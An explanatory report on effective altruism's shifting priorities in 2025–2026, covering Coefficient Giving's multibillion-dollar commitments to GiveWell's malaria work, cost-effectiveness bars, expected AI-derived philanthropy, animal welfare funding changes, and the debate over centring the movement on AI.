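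The cuts also reached the large international agencies. Gavi, which buys vaccines for poor countries, had scaled back its malaria vaccination plans because it was short of money. In November 2026 it announced a grant of up to $214 million from GiveWell, funded by Coefficient Giving. The grant would let Gavi support vaccination for 85% of eligible children in areas with moderate or high transmission, up from 70%. Gavi's board still had to approve the grant in December, according to allAfrica's *Gavi Seeks Sh28bn Grant to Expand Malaria Vaccination in Africa*.

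Coefficient Giving did not list the aid cuts among the reasons it published in July for increasing its support for GiveWell, though some EA Forum readers assumed they were the cause. Berger had written in March that the retreat of government aid was one source of good new opportunities. The cuts probably mattered indirectly, by leaving more good programmes without a funder.

### From $175 million to $4.5 billion

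Coefficient Giving's commitments to GiveWell's recommendations grew in steps.

| Announced | Period | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| October 2023 | Three years | $300 million |
| December 2025 | 2026 | $175 million |
| July 2026 | 2026 | $1 billion, including the $175 million |
| November 2026 | 2027, for GiveWell's core grants | $1.5 billion |
| November 2026 | 2027 and 2028, for malaria | $2 billion |

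When Coefficient Giving made the 2023 commitment, GiveWell did not expect the support to continue past 2025. In December 2025, *Allocating $175M to GiveWell's Recommendations for 2026* (2025) put the new commitment at a little over 10% of Coefficient Giving's planned giving for the year and warned that GiveWell probably could not spend all of it in time. Seven months later, Coefficient Giving raised the figure almost sixfold. *Increasing Our 2026 Allocation to GiveWell's Recommendations to $1 Billion* (2026) called the increase "a one-off surge rather than a new steady state".

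In September, Coefficient Giving was still calling the surge a one-off. At the end of November it promised $3.5 billion more, so the surge will last at least three years. Reid wrote that the reasoning was largely the same as in July.

By the end of November, Coefficient Giving had granted $373 million of its 2026 commitment and had about $627 million left. The amount granted was still more than twice what it had once thought GiveWell would struggle to spend.

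The largest of the new grants pays for bed nets in the Democratic Republic of the Congo. In August, Coefficient Giving (2026) announced $276 million for the Against Malaria Foundation, with $212 million of its own and $64 million from GiveWell. It called this its largest grant ever, and its share alone exceeds its largest AI safety grant, $160 million to Resolution. About one in 12 Congolese children dies before age five, and GiveWell attributes more than half of those deaths to malaria. Ten of the country's 26 provinces had no funding for the next round of net distributions.

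The charity will buy about 90 million nets and distribute them between 2027 and 2029. Nearly every household should receive nets at least once, and five of the worst-affected areas should get a second round if the national malaria programme agrees. GiveWell expects the campaign to prevent roughly 67,000 deaths at about $4,100 per death prevented, slightly below its recent average for top charities.

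Nets last about three years, so the final ones will still be protecting children in 2032. A funder who thought transformative AI was likely by 2029 would expect it to arrive before some of this benefit. But under the forecasts that 80,000 Hours now uses, most of the benefit would come before transformative AI.

Most of the later money is also for malaria, which killed about 610,000 people in 2024, more than in 2015. Coefficient Giving will give the malaria money to GiveWell, which will choose and make the grants. Previously, Coefficient Giving made each grant itself on GiveWell's advice. GiveWell will begin with a partnership with the Global Fund, the largest international funder of malaria programmes. The partnership concentrates on the countries with the most malaria and pays only for programmes that clear GiveWell's funding bar. The Global Fund's *Global Fund and GiveWell Join Forces to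 Accelerate Progress Against Malaria* (2026) announced an initial $55 million.

### What a lower funding bar means

An EA Forum post reported that in 2026 GiveWell lowered its funding bar from 8 to 6 times its benchmark and Coefficient Giving lowered its bar from 2,000 to 1,000. The organizations' own pages confirm these figures, which are in different units.

GiveWell compares programmes with giving money to someone who lives on $2.15 a day. It counts doubling that person's consumption for a year as one unit of good. GiveWell (2026) estimates that a dollar given this way buys about 0.003 units, so a unit costs about $333. A unit costs about $42 from a programme that is 8 times as cost-effective as this benchmark, and about $56 from one that is 6 times as cost-effective. GiveWell will therefore now pay up to a third more for the same amount of good.

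Coefficient Giving measures the good its grants do against the value of a dollar to someone who earns $50,000 a year. At a bar of 1,000x, each dollar must do as much good as giving that person $1,000. For health programmes, that means saving a year of healthy life for $100 or less, compared with $50 at 2,000x. The change returns the bar to its 2022–23 level.

Coefficient Giving and GiveWell use different units for their bars, so the bars must be converted before they can be compared. In December 2025, Coefficient Giving estimated that 2,000x in its units was about equal to 9x in GiveWell's.

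| | Late 2025 | July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| GiveWell's bar | 8x | 6x |
| Coefficient Giving's bar, in its own units | 2,000x | 1,000x |
| Coefficient Giving's bar, in GiveWell's units | About 9x | About 4.5x |

Coefficient Giving's cost-effectiveness bar had been slightly stricter than GiveWell's but became looser. Coefficient Giving argues that when two organizations' bars differ, moving money to the one with the stricter bar does more good without spending more. It therefore had a reason to send GiveWell more money until GiveWell's bar fell further. If GiveWell's bar did not fall, Coefficient Giving said it might raise its own bar or move money from its other global health work.

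The two organizations also differ in how quickly their grants become less cost-effective as spending grows. GiveWell mostly supports the direct delivery of health programmes, so providing nets to one more district is usually almost as cost-effective as providing them to the last. Coefficient Giving's own portfolio includes more scientific research and advocacy, where good projects run out sooner. Lowering the bar therefore allows much more extra spending at GiveWell than elsewhere, which helps to explain how one commitment could grow almost sixfold when the bar was halved.

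The conversion is the least certain part of the calculation. In 2025 Coefficient Giving and GiveWell rated samples of each other's grants. Coefficient Giving's estimates for GiveWell's grants were only 1.11 times as high as GiveWell's own, but its estimates for its own grants were about three times as high as GiveWell's estimates for them. Many of Coefficient Giving's grants fund risky research and policy work, and GiveWell is more sceptical of such projects. Coefficient Giving gave the two views equal weight and raised its adjustment factor from 1.18 to 1.6. This change and a higher estimate of how much of GiveWell's benefit comes through health raised Coefficient Giving's rating of GiveWell's recommendations by 44%.

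Coefficient Giving would have had less reason to fund GiveWell if it had trusted only its own estimates, and more if it had trusted only GiveWell's. The threefold disagreement between the estimates is larger than the change in either funding bar. Coefficient Giving accepts that nobody should take the estimates literally, and GiveWell puts less weight on such comparisons. Among Coefficient Giving's leaders, Berger sees some value beyond the calculation in worldview diversification, because GiveWell's grants are safer and have better evidence, while Reid thinks the comparison of bars already covers this.

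Lowering the bar means that each additional dollar does less good, as Coefficient Giving acknowledges. But GiveWell expects to grant about $1 billion in 2026, and it estimates that only about $90 million of that will go to grants it might not have made without lowering its bar. Most of its grants are still well above the bar. One of them, $10 million for contraceptives and other reproductive health supplies, scored about 19 times the benchmark.

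Based on recent research, GiveWell now thinks that GiveDirectly's cash transfers do three to four times as much good as its benchmark. A programme that just clears the 6x bar is therefore about 1.5 to 2 times as good as giving poor people cash, and one at Coefficient Giving's 4.5x bar could be barely better. If the bars fall much further, the simplest way to spend the extra money may be to give it out as cash.

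### Why the expectation of AI wealth sped up giving

In July, Coefficient Giving's main reason for spending faster was that it expected more money later, from both Good Ventures and new donors. For example, suppose the best programmes can absorb $500 million a year and save a life for every $4,000, while further spending costs $8,000 per life. If donors planned to give $300 million this year and $1 billion in 2029, moving $200 million from 2029 to this year would let that money save 50,000 people instead of 25,000. Spending sooner also gives charities more time to grow.

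Coefficient Giving said its expectations had changed a lot within a few months, because much of the future money depended on "the valuations of some extremely volatile assets". It did not name the assets, but they are most likely shares in AI companies. It also said that the money might never come.

In September, Coefficient Giving's *We're Scaling Our Global Health & Wellbeing Giving* (2026) divided the uncertainty into three parts: what the assets will be worth, how much of them the owners will soon give away, and how much of that will go to global health and wellbeing. Errors in these estimates multiply. Coefficient Giving still thought the total was as likely to be much larger than it expected as to be low or zero, and preferred to act now and adjust later.

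Coefficient Giving expects that transformative AI, if people handle it safely, could make the world much richer and reduce the need for global health donations. Donations would then do less good later, so a funder with a fixed sum should spend it sooner, for example on bed nets. Some people in the movement had drawn the opposite conclusion from a similar premise, arguing that malaria charities were hardly worth funding because AI would soon solve the problem.

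Coefficient Giving called AI timelines a secondary factor in the faster giving and noted that Berger and Reid had different timelines. By November, Reid no longer gave AI as a reason. Shorter timelines probably sped up the giving a little, and the prospect of AI wealth probably sped it up much more. Coefficient Giving has also invited proposals on what transformative AI would mean for the rest of its global health and wellbeing work.

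### How much AI wealth might reach these causes

Anthropic went public on 19 November 2026 at a valuation of $1.5 trillion. Its seven co-founders say they will give away 80% of their equity, which was worth $112 billion at the offer price, according to KSL's *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall*. The company also plans to put 5% of its shares into a public benefit fund. Many employees cannot sell or donate most of their shares until spring 2027.

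By the following Tuesday, Anthropic's shares had fallen below the offer price and the company was worth a little over $1 trillion, as Dagens PS's *Därför leder Anthropics IPO till en boom för välgörenhet* reported. The Swedish newspaper added that the founders' pledges are voluntary and can be withdrawn. More than 60 current and former employees have separately pledged at least 10% of their income through Giving What We Can.

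Nobody knows how much of this will go to global health. If the founders gave away 5% of their pledge each year and 10% of that went to global health, the field would receive about $560 million a year at the offer price. If the shares lost half their value, the founders gave away 2% a year and 5% of that went to global health, the field would receive about $56 million a year. Neither sum would replace Coefficient Giving's promises to GiveWell, which average $1.5 billion a year from 2026 to 2028. Employees, the company's fund and shareholders in other AI companies could add much more.

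Benjamin Soskis, a historian of philanthropy, told the Associated Press that few technology executives had managed to give away their whole fortunes, though he thought the sense of danger and promise around AI might make this group give faster. Kumar Garg, who runs a nonprofit that matches donors with scientific projects, said that spending charitable money well is hard.

### Objections to the GiveWell commitments

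One critic on the EA Forum thought the $1 billion was a mistake because donations to AI safety, biosecurity, American democracy and some new technologies would do much more good over ten years, but offered no estimate. Others replied that Coefficient Giving had far more than $1 billion, and that Moskovitz had said its budgets were surging in every category. The critic said this made them much less opposed.

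The reply is convincing for 2026, because Coefficient Giving's AI grants are limited mainly by the number of grantmakers, and giving money to GiveWell occupies few of them. The reply is weaker over a longer period. The $4.5 billion is about a fifth of the roughly $21 billion that Forbes India attributed to Moskovitz and Good Ventures, although their assets have probably grown since. If the expected donors never appear, the money spent on malaria in 2027 will leave less for every other cause in the 2030s, including AI.

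Another critic, who helps run a competing global health fund and disclosed the conflict of interest, worried about the concentration of power. He argued that AI wealth and short timelines now determined the budgets for bed nets, vitamin A and vaccination, and that the movement's two largest funders depended on the same volatile source. He thought people who give thousands of dollars should keep supporting GiveWell, but people who give millions should help build other organizations.

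GiveWell's dependence on Coefficient Giving has clearly grown. In 2024 Coefficient Giving supplied $108 million of the $415 million GiveWell raised, or about a quarter. If Coefficient Giving spends half of its malaria money in 2027 and other donors give $500 million, close to what they put into GiveWell's funds in 2025, Coefficient Giving will supply more than four-fifths of the total. GiveWell lets no donor cover more than 20% of its running costs, which protects its staff from this dependence but not the charities it funds.

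Good Ventures is mostly spending money that Moskovitz made from Facebook and Asana, so a crash in AI shares would not cancel the nets it has already paid for. But it would remove the donors who were supposed to take over, and it would probably reduce the value of Good Ventures' own investments. Clinics and national programmes that had expanded would then face a sudden drop in funding. Coefficient Giving says it wants the field to rely less on any single funder, including itself, but in the short run its commitments have increased that reliance.

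People also disagreed about how much money GiveWell could use. A GiveWell employee, writing in a personal capacity, recalled that many people had thought it could grant at most $500–600 million in 2026, and that GiveWell then roughly doubled its expectations when more money came in. The critic replied that GiveWell had usually received more than it granted. GiveWell's 2025 figures, published a month later, supported him, as did the $627 million of the 2026 commitment that remained in late November. GiveWell has promised to tell donors if it reaches the point where other options would do more good.

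The head of a flour fortification charity that GiveWell supports welcomed the money but feared that most of it would go to large organizations, because they can absorb it fastest, and that they might draw staff away from smaller charities that try new things. He also worried that pressure to spend quickly would squeeze out slow checks on whether programmes work, such as blood tests for anaemia, which can take a year to show a change. Two very large grants announced in 2026, to the Against Malaria Foundation and Gavi, fit his prediction. But bed nets have unusually good evidence behind them, and GiveWell has a team that looks for programmes in areas it has not funded before. The risk is larger for 2027, when GiveWell will have to place several times as much money.

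### Animal welfare after Good Ventures narrowed its giving

Funding for animal welfare groups changed before 80,000 Hours changed its strategy. In June 2024, Good Ventures announced that it would stop funding several sub-causes through Open Philanthropy and would not expand into new causes by default. These sub-causes made up less than 5% of its annual grants and less than 10% of any one focus area. Good Ventures apologized to the grantees and said the decision did not reflect the value of their work.

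Neither organization published a list of what it was dropping. A commenter on *An update from Good Ventures* named wild animal welfare, the welfare of all invertebrates (including farmed shrimp), and digital minds, meaning the possibility that AI systems have experiences that matter morally, as areas being dropped. Good Ventures said it hoped other donors would take over, eventually giving these fields a broader base of funding.

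Good Ventures dropped digital minds, itself an AI cause, while planning to keep increasing its grants in its main areas, including farm animals, so it was not moving money from animals to AI. But the decision hurt work that some effective altruists value very highly, such as shrimp welfare. A funder who thought this work was even a small fraction as cost-effective as they estimate would have kept funding it.

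Wild Animal Initiative, which studies how to improve the lives of wild animals, had received about half its budget from Open Philanthropy. The Navigation Fund, another foundation, made a non-binding commitment to support, through 2026, all the recurring grantees that Open Philanthropy's farm animal programme could no longer fund. In *Update on the wild animal welfare funding landscape*, Wild Animal Initiative welcomed the help but warned that it could not count on this support after 2026. It set out to find more small and medium-sized donors.

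Rethink Priorities lost the source of much of its funding for research on shrimp, insects and wild animals. In *Has your organisation lost funding due to the Good Ventures funding shift?*, one of its staff reported that The Navigation Fund would keep the insect work funded through 2026, but that other projects on invertebrates and wild animals had no secure funding. They also estimated, with some uncertainty, that Rethink Priorities had lost significant funding for digital sentience research and had replaced only part of it.

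The EA Animal Welfare Fund, which pools donations from many people, also hoped to give more in these areas. Its larger grants to groups with strong records run from $150,000 to $400,000, according to *Animal Welfare Fund payout recommendations*. Grants of that size can keep a small research group going but would cover only part of the budget of an organization that had lost a major funder.

Mainstream animal welfare work fared better. In 2024 Open Philanthropy gave $12.38 million to Mercy for Animals for campaigns to make companies treat farm animals better. Open Philanthropy's *Ambitious Impact — Farm Animal Welfare Charity Incubator (2024)* (2024) records another $1.3 million over two years to help start farm animal charities. Berger reported that nearly every Coefficient Giving fund had a higher budget in 2026. He did not give a figure for farm animals, and the global health announcements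 that July and September did not include one.

Berger credits the farm animal programme with improving the lives of over 3 billion animals, mostly by persuading companies to improve conditions in their supply chains. He projects that the reforms it has already helped to win will improve the lives of 10 billion more over the next ten years if they stay in place. That condition matters more on short timelines, because AI may change the industry within the same ten years, and a cheaper way of raising animals could give companies a reason to abandon their commitments. A bed net's benefits, by contrast, arrive within three years and do not depend on a company keeping its promises.

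Animal charities have done less than global health funders to adapt their plans to AI, at least financially. The clearest link between animal welfare and AI is research on whether AI systems can suffer, which draws on methods for judging whether insects and shrimp can. The movement's largest donor withdrew from both invertebrate and AI welfare in the same decision. Some animal charities now hope for donations from Anthropic's newly rich employees, which would broaden their funding base, though these donors' wealth depends on AI.

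### Less attention, more money

While these budgets grew, 80,000 Hours stopped planning new articles on global health and factory farming and put less effort into finding jobs in either field. This did not reduce the money available for either field. Donors doubled their gifts to GiveWell's funds in 2025, evidently without needing 80,000 Hours' articles to persuade them.

The shift toward AI may have left fewer people to spend global health money well. Coefficient Giving thinks a big question for global health is whether there will be enough fundable plans and leaders ready to carry them out. In September it offered $200,000 to $10 million to people developing ideas for new funds, and $10 million to $50 million or more to funds ready to operate at scale. Each fund must have a general manager responsible for solving a particular problem, such as lead poisoning, and should be able to absorb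 over $100 million from other donors within several years.

GiveWell, at least, has been able to recruit: its research team grew from 38 to 79 people in two years, a period that included the 80,000 Hours announcement. But researchers are easier to find than people who can run a $100 million fund, and a careers charity mostly influences people who will be ready for such jobs in five or ten years. If 80,000 Hours has reduced the supply of such people, global health and animal charities will notice in the 2030s, when the new donors are supposed to have arrived.

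## The dispute over whether effective altruism should centre on AI

Coefficient Giving was spending more on both malaria and AI, so the argument within effective altruism was only partly about money. Many of the movement's best-known members now believed AI was the most important problem. People disagreed about whether the movement should keep comparing causes, fade away as AI safety became its own field, or return to focusing on poverty and animal welfare.

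### The Centre for Effective Altruism stays general

CEA could have made the same choice as 80,000 Hours. Its board was open to a change of direction during the search that led to Zach's appointment as chief executive. He kept the organization general, and in March 2025 he and Oscar restated in *Stewardship* that CEA would follow EA principles "rather than becoming an AI org".

CEA promotes ways of choosing a cause, such as impartiality, and leaves the choice to the individual. Its moderators don't accept or reject EA Forum posts according to cause, and it supports local groups whose members work on different problems. Zach argued that this mixture changes people's minds. In a 2019 survey, 42% of respondents had changed their preferred cause since joining. He also cited his own experience. A friend had tried for years to interest him in AI safety without mentioning effective altruism, and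 had failed. Zach then took a job at Open Philanthropy because he wanted to help people and didn't want to specialize. He thought AI safety was a delusion of privileged people in technology, but he was persuaded to take it seriously by long conversations with colleagues who shared his values, many of them vegans who gave a tenth of their income to the poor.

Zach listened to the case for AI because he already trusted the people making it. A movement with several causes can build that trust first in a way that an AI safety course can't, though one chief executive's story doesn't prove much about recruitment.

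When 80,000 Hours announced its new strategy, Oscar replied for CEA in the comments. He said 80,000 Hours was putting EA principles into practice by responding to new information, and he agreed that reducing AI risk was critically important, though he said CEA might disagree about some particulars. He was sad that 80,000 Hours would do less for the wider movement, and said CEA might fill some of the gaps.

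In 2025 the Centre for Effective Altruism (CEA) launched a four-day online course for people who want to change careers and took over a board that lists opportunities in the movement. CEA also merged with EA Funds, which pools donations for several causes, and grew from 42 to 66 staff. Zach and Oscar reported that the animal fund, which grew most, raised $9.9 million in 2025, almost as much as in the previous three years combined. They planned to relaunch the Long Term Future Fund with a new name and scope. They also planned to hire full-time heads for that fund and the one that supports the movement's infrastructure, and possibly for the global health fund.

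CEA has never treated all causes equally, however. A third of the main-stage content at its 2023 EA Global conferences covered questions common to all causes. Of the rest, 64% was about threats to humanity's survival, 21% about global health and 15% about animals. Zach expected AI safety to keep getting the most attention, though he sometimes worried that this could go too far. CEA and 80,000 Hours both put AI first, and they differ mainly in that CEA still spends much of its effort on people who don't put AI first.

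One critic on the EA Forum supported the principles-first approach but thought CEA was pursuing it badly by focusing on growth. They thought the movement had become more ideological and less interested in the truth, and wanted CEA to ask first whether it still lived by its own principles. CEA mostly measures how many people engage with its programmes and how deeply. Those figures rose by 20–25% in 2025, but they would also rise if more people arrived with their minds already made up about AI.

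### MacAskill's proposal

In October 2025 William MacAskill published *Effective altruism in the age of AGI*, based on a memo for a meeting of the movement's leaders. He rejected the view that effective altruism had done its job and could fade away now that AI safety was a movement in its own right. He also rejected the view that it should return to its classic causes, such as global health and animal welfare.

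*The sad decline of effective altruism* is a good example of the second attitude. Its author liked the early movement, which took its philosophy from Peter Singer and its practical side mainly from GiveWell. Giving away a tenth of one's income, judging charities harshly and not eating meat were somewhat radical, but the author saw each as an extension of something most people already do, such as giving to charity or caring about the well-being of cats and dogs. It is much harder to see a career in AI governance as an extension of ordinary habits.

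MacAskill wanted effective altruists to take on the task of making the transition to a world after AGI go well, which he thought was much broader than AI safety as people usually understand it. They would continue their work on global health, animals, AI safety and biosecurity, and add problems that hardly anyone was working on:

- the welfare of AI systems, if they turn out to have experiences that matter
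- the character that companies give their AI systems
- AI that persuades people or damages their ability to work out what is true
- concentration of power in the hands of a few people
- the governance of space

He thought that one more person in these areas would generally do more good than one more person in technical AI safety or related governance work. Few people work in these areas, and they need people who reason carefully about unfamiliar moral questions and change their minds quickly. In response to those who would let the movement fade, he argued that somebody still has to decide which parts of the transition matter most, and that effective altruists have practice comparing problems.

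The proposal is closer than its title suggests to what 80,000 Hours was already doing. The charity had placed AI-enabled power grabs near the top of its problem list that June. Its chief executive, Niel Bowerman, had spent several weeks comparing priorities within AI, including coups by people who control AI, the rights and welfare of digital minds, and catastrophic misalignment. MacAskill differs from 80,000 Hours mainly in wanting the movement to keep working on its older causes too.

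The proposal depends on whether people have to solve these problems before AI becomes very powerful. Staff at 80,000 Hours debated whether this is true of AI welfare. Early work is valuable if bad laws or a bad public debate could lock in how people treat AI systems for a long time. It is much less urgent if later generations could easily correct the mistakes, perhaps with help from better AI, and the small number of people working on it is then a weaker reason to join them.

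Funding is a more immediate difficulty. Good Ventures, the movement's largest donor, stopped supporting work on digital minds in 2024, before MacAskill recommended it as one of his new areas. Members weren't enthusiastic either. In a 2022 survey, 27% agreed that most of the expected value of the future comes from the experiences of digital or other non-biological minds, while 43% disagreed. People who reject that claim can still want companies to treat AI systems decently, but accepting it would be a strong reason to prioritise the problem.

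People who want to return to the classic causes would gain little from the plan. They could continue their work, but new effort would go elsewhere, as it does at 80,000 Hours. The plan also fits awkwardly with CEA's practice of asking newcomers an open question about how to do the most good, because a movement with a mission to manage the arrival of AGI would already have answered part of it.

### Can AI safety lose sight of doing good?

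Matt Reardon, a former 80,000 Hours adviser, had raised a related worry in May 2025 in *The soul of EA is in trouble* (Reardon, 2025). He described people who used to call themselves effective altruists and now said only that they worked on AI safety. He did not object to people dropping the label, which can get in the way of alliances, but he feared they would also stop asking whether their work did any good.

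He began by describing a retreat run by a local group that had dropped "effective altruism" from its name. Only three or four of the roughly 25 people there were vegetarian or vegan, where he would have expected around 70%, and a talk on earning to give met with polite puzzlement. But he said he had partly fictionalized this account, so it is more an illustration than evidence.

His more useful example is an AI safety course from BlueDot Impact. Its short reading on AI risks covered discrimination, copyright, workers' rights, privacy, loneliness and self-driving car accidents before the dangers he considered most serious. More than once he met someone who had finished the course and seemed not to know that anyone thought AI could threaten humanity's survival. He understood why a course would start with familiar problems, since that attracts capable people who might be put off by talk of extinction,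 but he doubted that they would all learn about the risk of extinction once they had jobs.

Reardon saw the same danger in organizations. A think tank that wants influence works on less important questions to build a reputation it can later use for what it cares about, as politicians often plan to do. A commenter described three ways this can fail. The organization may never decide that it has enough influence, and never use it. Its values may change a little with each compromise, as new staff arrive and the most committed ones leave. Or its staff may simply want status, which they used to get from other effective altruists for reducing risk and now get from officials for impressive meetings. Reardon thought all three were happening and making each other worse, though he didn't yet see a crisis.

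He suggested that people working on AI regularly compare their projects with work on factory farming and on child deaths from disease. This would force them to explain how, for example, a paper on regulatory costs for software developers reduces the risk of catastrophe. He also said that by turning to AI, 80,000 Hours was "effectively saying the analysis is done".

Arden Koehler, who runs the charity's web programme, shared several of his worries but said he was wrong about this. Her team thought that before readers could do much more good, they needed to understand how transformative AI might be, learn to think about impact as effective altruists do, and move into a better position in their careers. Pursuing all three makes the website more complicated and drives some readers away, but she thought it was worthwhile because people might otherwise take any job with "AI safety" in its title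 without asking whether it helped. She also said she would love to see more research comparing causes.

Koehler's examples show that 80,000 Hours still compares problems within AI, but not that it still compares AI with other causes. By March 2026 it had stopped investigating problems unrelated to advanced AI. Reardon was therefore right about the comparison between causes but too harsh about the organization's work within AI.

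Koehler has also argued that the movement isn't dying. In her view it had a quiet period after FTX and then recovered, and long-standing members still do the work even if they spend less time on the Forum. She thought short timelines leave less time for debate and make it more necessary to act under uncertainty, and that it was reasonable to be sad about this. In 2026, someone who works on another cause still wanted to use evidence to do good, but thought people outside AI safety got less from the community, professionally and socially, than they had in 2022. Both accounts are believable, since Koehler works on the cause that has grown.

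### Ways into AI safety that bypass the movement

People such as BlueDot's students can now join AI safety without first learning about other effective altruist causes, such as malaria nets. Kairos, a field-building organization to which Coefficient Giving promised $50 million, started within CEA. An EA Forum user reports that it now handles most support for university AI safety groups. Reardon wrote that some local and university groups had also switched from effective altruism to AI safety, or to "AI security".

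AI safety also has its own research institutions. According to Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity*, newcomers can get training, find funding and publish work as quickly as new models are released, without leaving the field. They skip academic journals partly because of short AGI timelines. Jacob Hilton, who runs the Alignment Research Center, told Transformer that someone who expects AGI in the next two years might not want to spend time writing papers.

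Nobody seems to have counted how many newcomers arrive this way, and surveys of effective altruists can't because they miss these people. Even so, the separate routes weaken the case for centring the whole movement on AI. If AI safety has its own courses, student groups and grantmakers, it needs effective altruism less as a recruiter. The movement's remaining contribution is the one Reardon and MacAskill value, asking which work matters most. But the two are still linked financially, because Coefficient Giving funds much of AI safety and gets most of its wealth from people the movement influenced.

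### What members want

In surveys by Rethink Priorities, members divide resources among causes more evenly than 80,000 Hours does. About 600 people answered a supplementary survey between December 2023 and January 2024, though not all of them answered every question. It asked what share of resources they would give to each of six areas. As Elsey and Moss, in *EA Survey*, report, the average answers were:

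| Cause | Average share |
|---|---|
| Global health and development | 29.7% |
| AI risks | 23.2% |
| Farm animal welfare | 18.7% |
| Other existential risks | 16.0% |
| Wild animal welfare | 5.1% |
| Other causes | 7.3% |

Which cause appears to lead depends on how the figures are grouped. AI and the other existential risks together come to 39.2%, well ahead of global health. The two animal causes together come to 23.8%, slightly ahead of AI alone. The averages also don't show what a typical respondent would choose. Elsey and Moss estimated that about half of respondents would give global health their largest share, or a share tied for largest, and that 37% would do the same for AI.

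*EA Survey 2024* (Pedersen and Moss) had about 1,850 responses. Respondents rated each cause on a five-point scale from deserving no resources to being the top priority, and could give more than one cause the top rating. About 70% rated AI risks a top or near-top priority, and about 70% did the same for global health and poverty. AI was a top priority for 35%, global health for 30%, animal welfare for 21% and biosecurity for 15%. Only AI and animal welfare had gained support since 2022.

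Respondents to the same survey also said what share of the movement's resources should go to each of four broad groups of causes. One group, "Longtermist (including global catastrophic risks)", covers pandemics and nuclear war as well as AI, so its share can't be compared directly with the AI figure from a year earlier. The table compares the shares reported in Ballan's *Which cause areas do Effective Altruism community members prioritize* with Lucas Moore's rough estimate of where the movement's money went in 2025.

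| Group of causes | All respondents | Highly engaged respondents | Money moved in 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Longtermist causes and catastrophic risks | 35.0% | 38.9% | About 30% |
| Near-term causes that help people | 36.6% | 29.6% | About 50%, plus 5% for climate change |
| Near-term causes that help animals | 24.3% | 26.1% | About 10% |
| Other | 10.0% | Not reported | About 5% |

The averages for all respondents add up to about 106%, so they are only a rough guide. But in 2025 the movement gave about as much of its money to catastrophic risks as its members wanted, and much less to animals than they wanted. Members who think AI gets too much attention are more likely reacting to the podcasts, conferences and career advice than to the grants. The comparison will look different for 2026, when AI could account for up to half of Coefficient Giving's total.

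Engagement affected the answers more than anything else Pedersen and Moss measured. Less involved people gave 45.8% to near-term human causes and 29.7% to longtermist ones, while highly involved people gave more to longtermist causes. The movement may persuade people through argument, as Zach hopes, or people who disagree may lose interest. A survey at a single date can't distinguish between these explanations. If people who care about poverty leave, the next average will shift toward AI even if nobody has changed their mind.

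All these answers also came before 80,000 Hours changed its strategy. One reader of Ballan's summary asked why there had been no 2025 survey.

Zach doesn't think CEA should copy members' preferences, because he sees the community as CEA's team and not its customers, and because some members have thought about causes much more than others. That is reasonable for an organization that wants to help the world rather than please its members. But CEA also presents itself as a steward of the movement, so it would have reason to explain a large gap between its programme and what members want.

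### Worldview diversification

The movement could be wrong about AI, or about the moral assumptions that put it first. Of the objections to concentrating on AI, this one comes closest to Coefficient Giving's own thinking. zdgroff, who works on AI, made a version of it when 80,000 Hours announced its decision. 80,000 Hours had itself written that factory farming may be humanity's greatest moral mistake, and he thought organizations should give some weight to rules of thumb of that kind as well as to expected value calculations. He also thought central organizations set the tone for everyone else.

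How much diversification this justifies depends on how quickly each cause runs out of good opportunities and how much better the preferred cause is. Suppose the good done in each cause grows with the square root of the money spent, so that quadrupling the money only doubles the good. If AI work would do 1.5 times as much good as another cause at equal spending, the best split between the two gives AI 69% of the budget. If it would do three times as much good, AI should get 90%. A funder could therefore believe in sharply diminishing returns and still put most of the money into one cause.

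The calculation requires measuring both causes in the same unit, and people who favour diversification doubt that this is possible. Someone unsure how much a shrimp's suffering matters compared with the survival of humanity has no agreed way to convert one into the other. Reserving a share of resources for each view guards against a disastrous mistake in that comparison, but does less good if the favoured view was right.

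A single charity doesn't need to cover the whole portfolio, though. Zach himself thinks the movement should have some organizations that promote principles and others that build particular fields, including AI safety. By that standard, 80,000 Hours could safely specialize if others covered the rest. They do, at least in funding, since Coefficient Giving has committed $4.5 billion to GiveWell's recommendations.

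The objection is much stronger when applied to recruitment, because nearly a third of the people Elsey and Moss surveyed thought they would probably not have joined a movement that ignored their favourite cause. Effective altruism hasn't dropped its other causes, but people who care about them now have fewer ways to hear about the movement.

Chana Messinger of 80,000 Hours was excited by the new strategy but said it might be a mistake in the long run if it amounted to "eating the seed corn". untanglerfish, an EA Forum user, similarly feared that AI safety would take over the wider movement irreversibly. Money can return to a neglected cause within a year, but rebuilding a group of people who understand it takes much longer. Diversification is therefore more valuable in training and advice than in grants, yet training and advice are where the movement has reduced it.

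### Relying on a few people's forecasts

In its announcement, 80,000 Hours supported the idea that AGI might arrive by 2030 with predictions on Metaculus, an Epoch analysis of the limits to growth in computing, the views of insiders at leading AI companies, and a discussion of the arguments on both sides from the group Convergence Analysis. These sources were less independent than they seem. The insiders had products to sell, and the Convergence Analysis writer was about to join 80,000 Hours. Forecasters on Metaculus presumably read the same analyses and heard the same executives.

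CEA has a related problem when it decides how much space to give each cause, because it gives some weight to the opinions of people in important positions in the movement. Zach explained that if leaders at an annual meeting say in a survey that existential risk matters most, the organizers may invite more people who work on it, and the next survey may then find even more support for it. He was ambivalent about relying on these opinions but thought the other considerations also favoured existential risk.

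A commenter on his post added funders to the list, arguing that what CEA can get money for affects who wants to work there, and that those staff then choose which experts to trust. CEA had held a conference on global catastrophic risks in 2024 partly because of its funder's priorities, though the 2025 conference in the same area had no theme. The commenter proposed that nobody should judge local organizers by the causes their members choose, and that funders who want people to work on existential risk should say so openly instead of calling it general effective altruism.

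Members don't correct for this by listening more to outsiders. In 2022, 23% agreed that the movement should defer to mainstream experts on most topics, and 46% disagreed. Pedersen and Moss found that people who gave AI a high priority were more likely to reject deferring to experts. They may be right to reject it, since the Forecasting Research Institute thinks the median expert on its own panel has underestimated recent progress. But people who distrust mainstream experts and read mostly each other's forecasts will be slow to notice if they are wrong.

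The objection weakens the case for hurrying more than it weakens the case for working on AI, which doesn't depend on AGI arriving by 2030.

### Research that compares causes

Effective altruists need research that compares causes to find out whether they have chosen the wrong one, but they have less of it than they used to. The Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford closed in April 2024 after the university's philosophy faculty had stopped it from hiring and raising money. The Global Priorities Institute, also at Oxford, studied how to compare ways of doing good and closed in 2025. That same year, 80,000 Hours removed global priorities research from its list of problems. Members' average rating of cause prioritization research also fell between 2020 and 2024.

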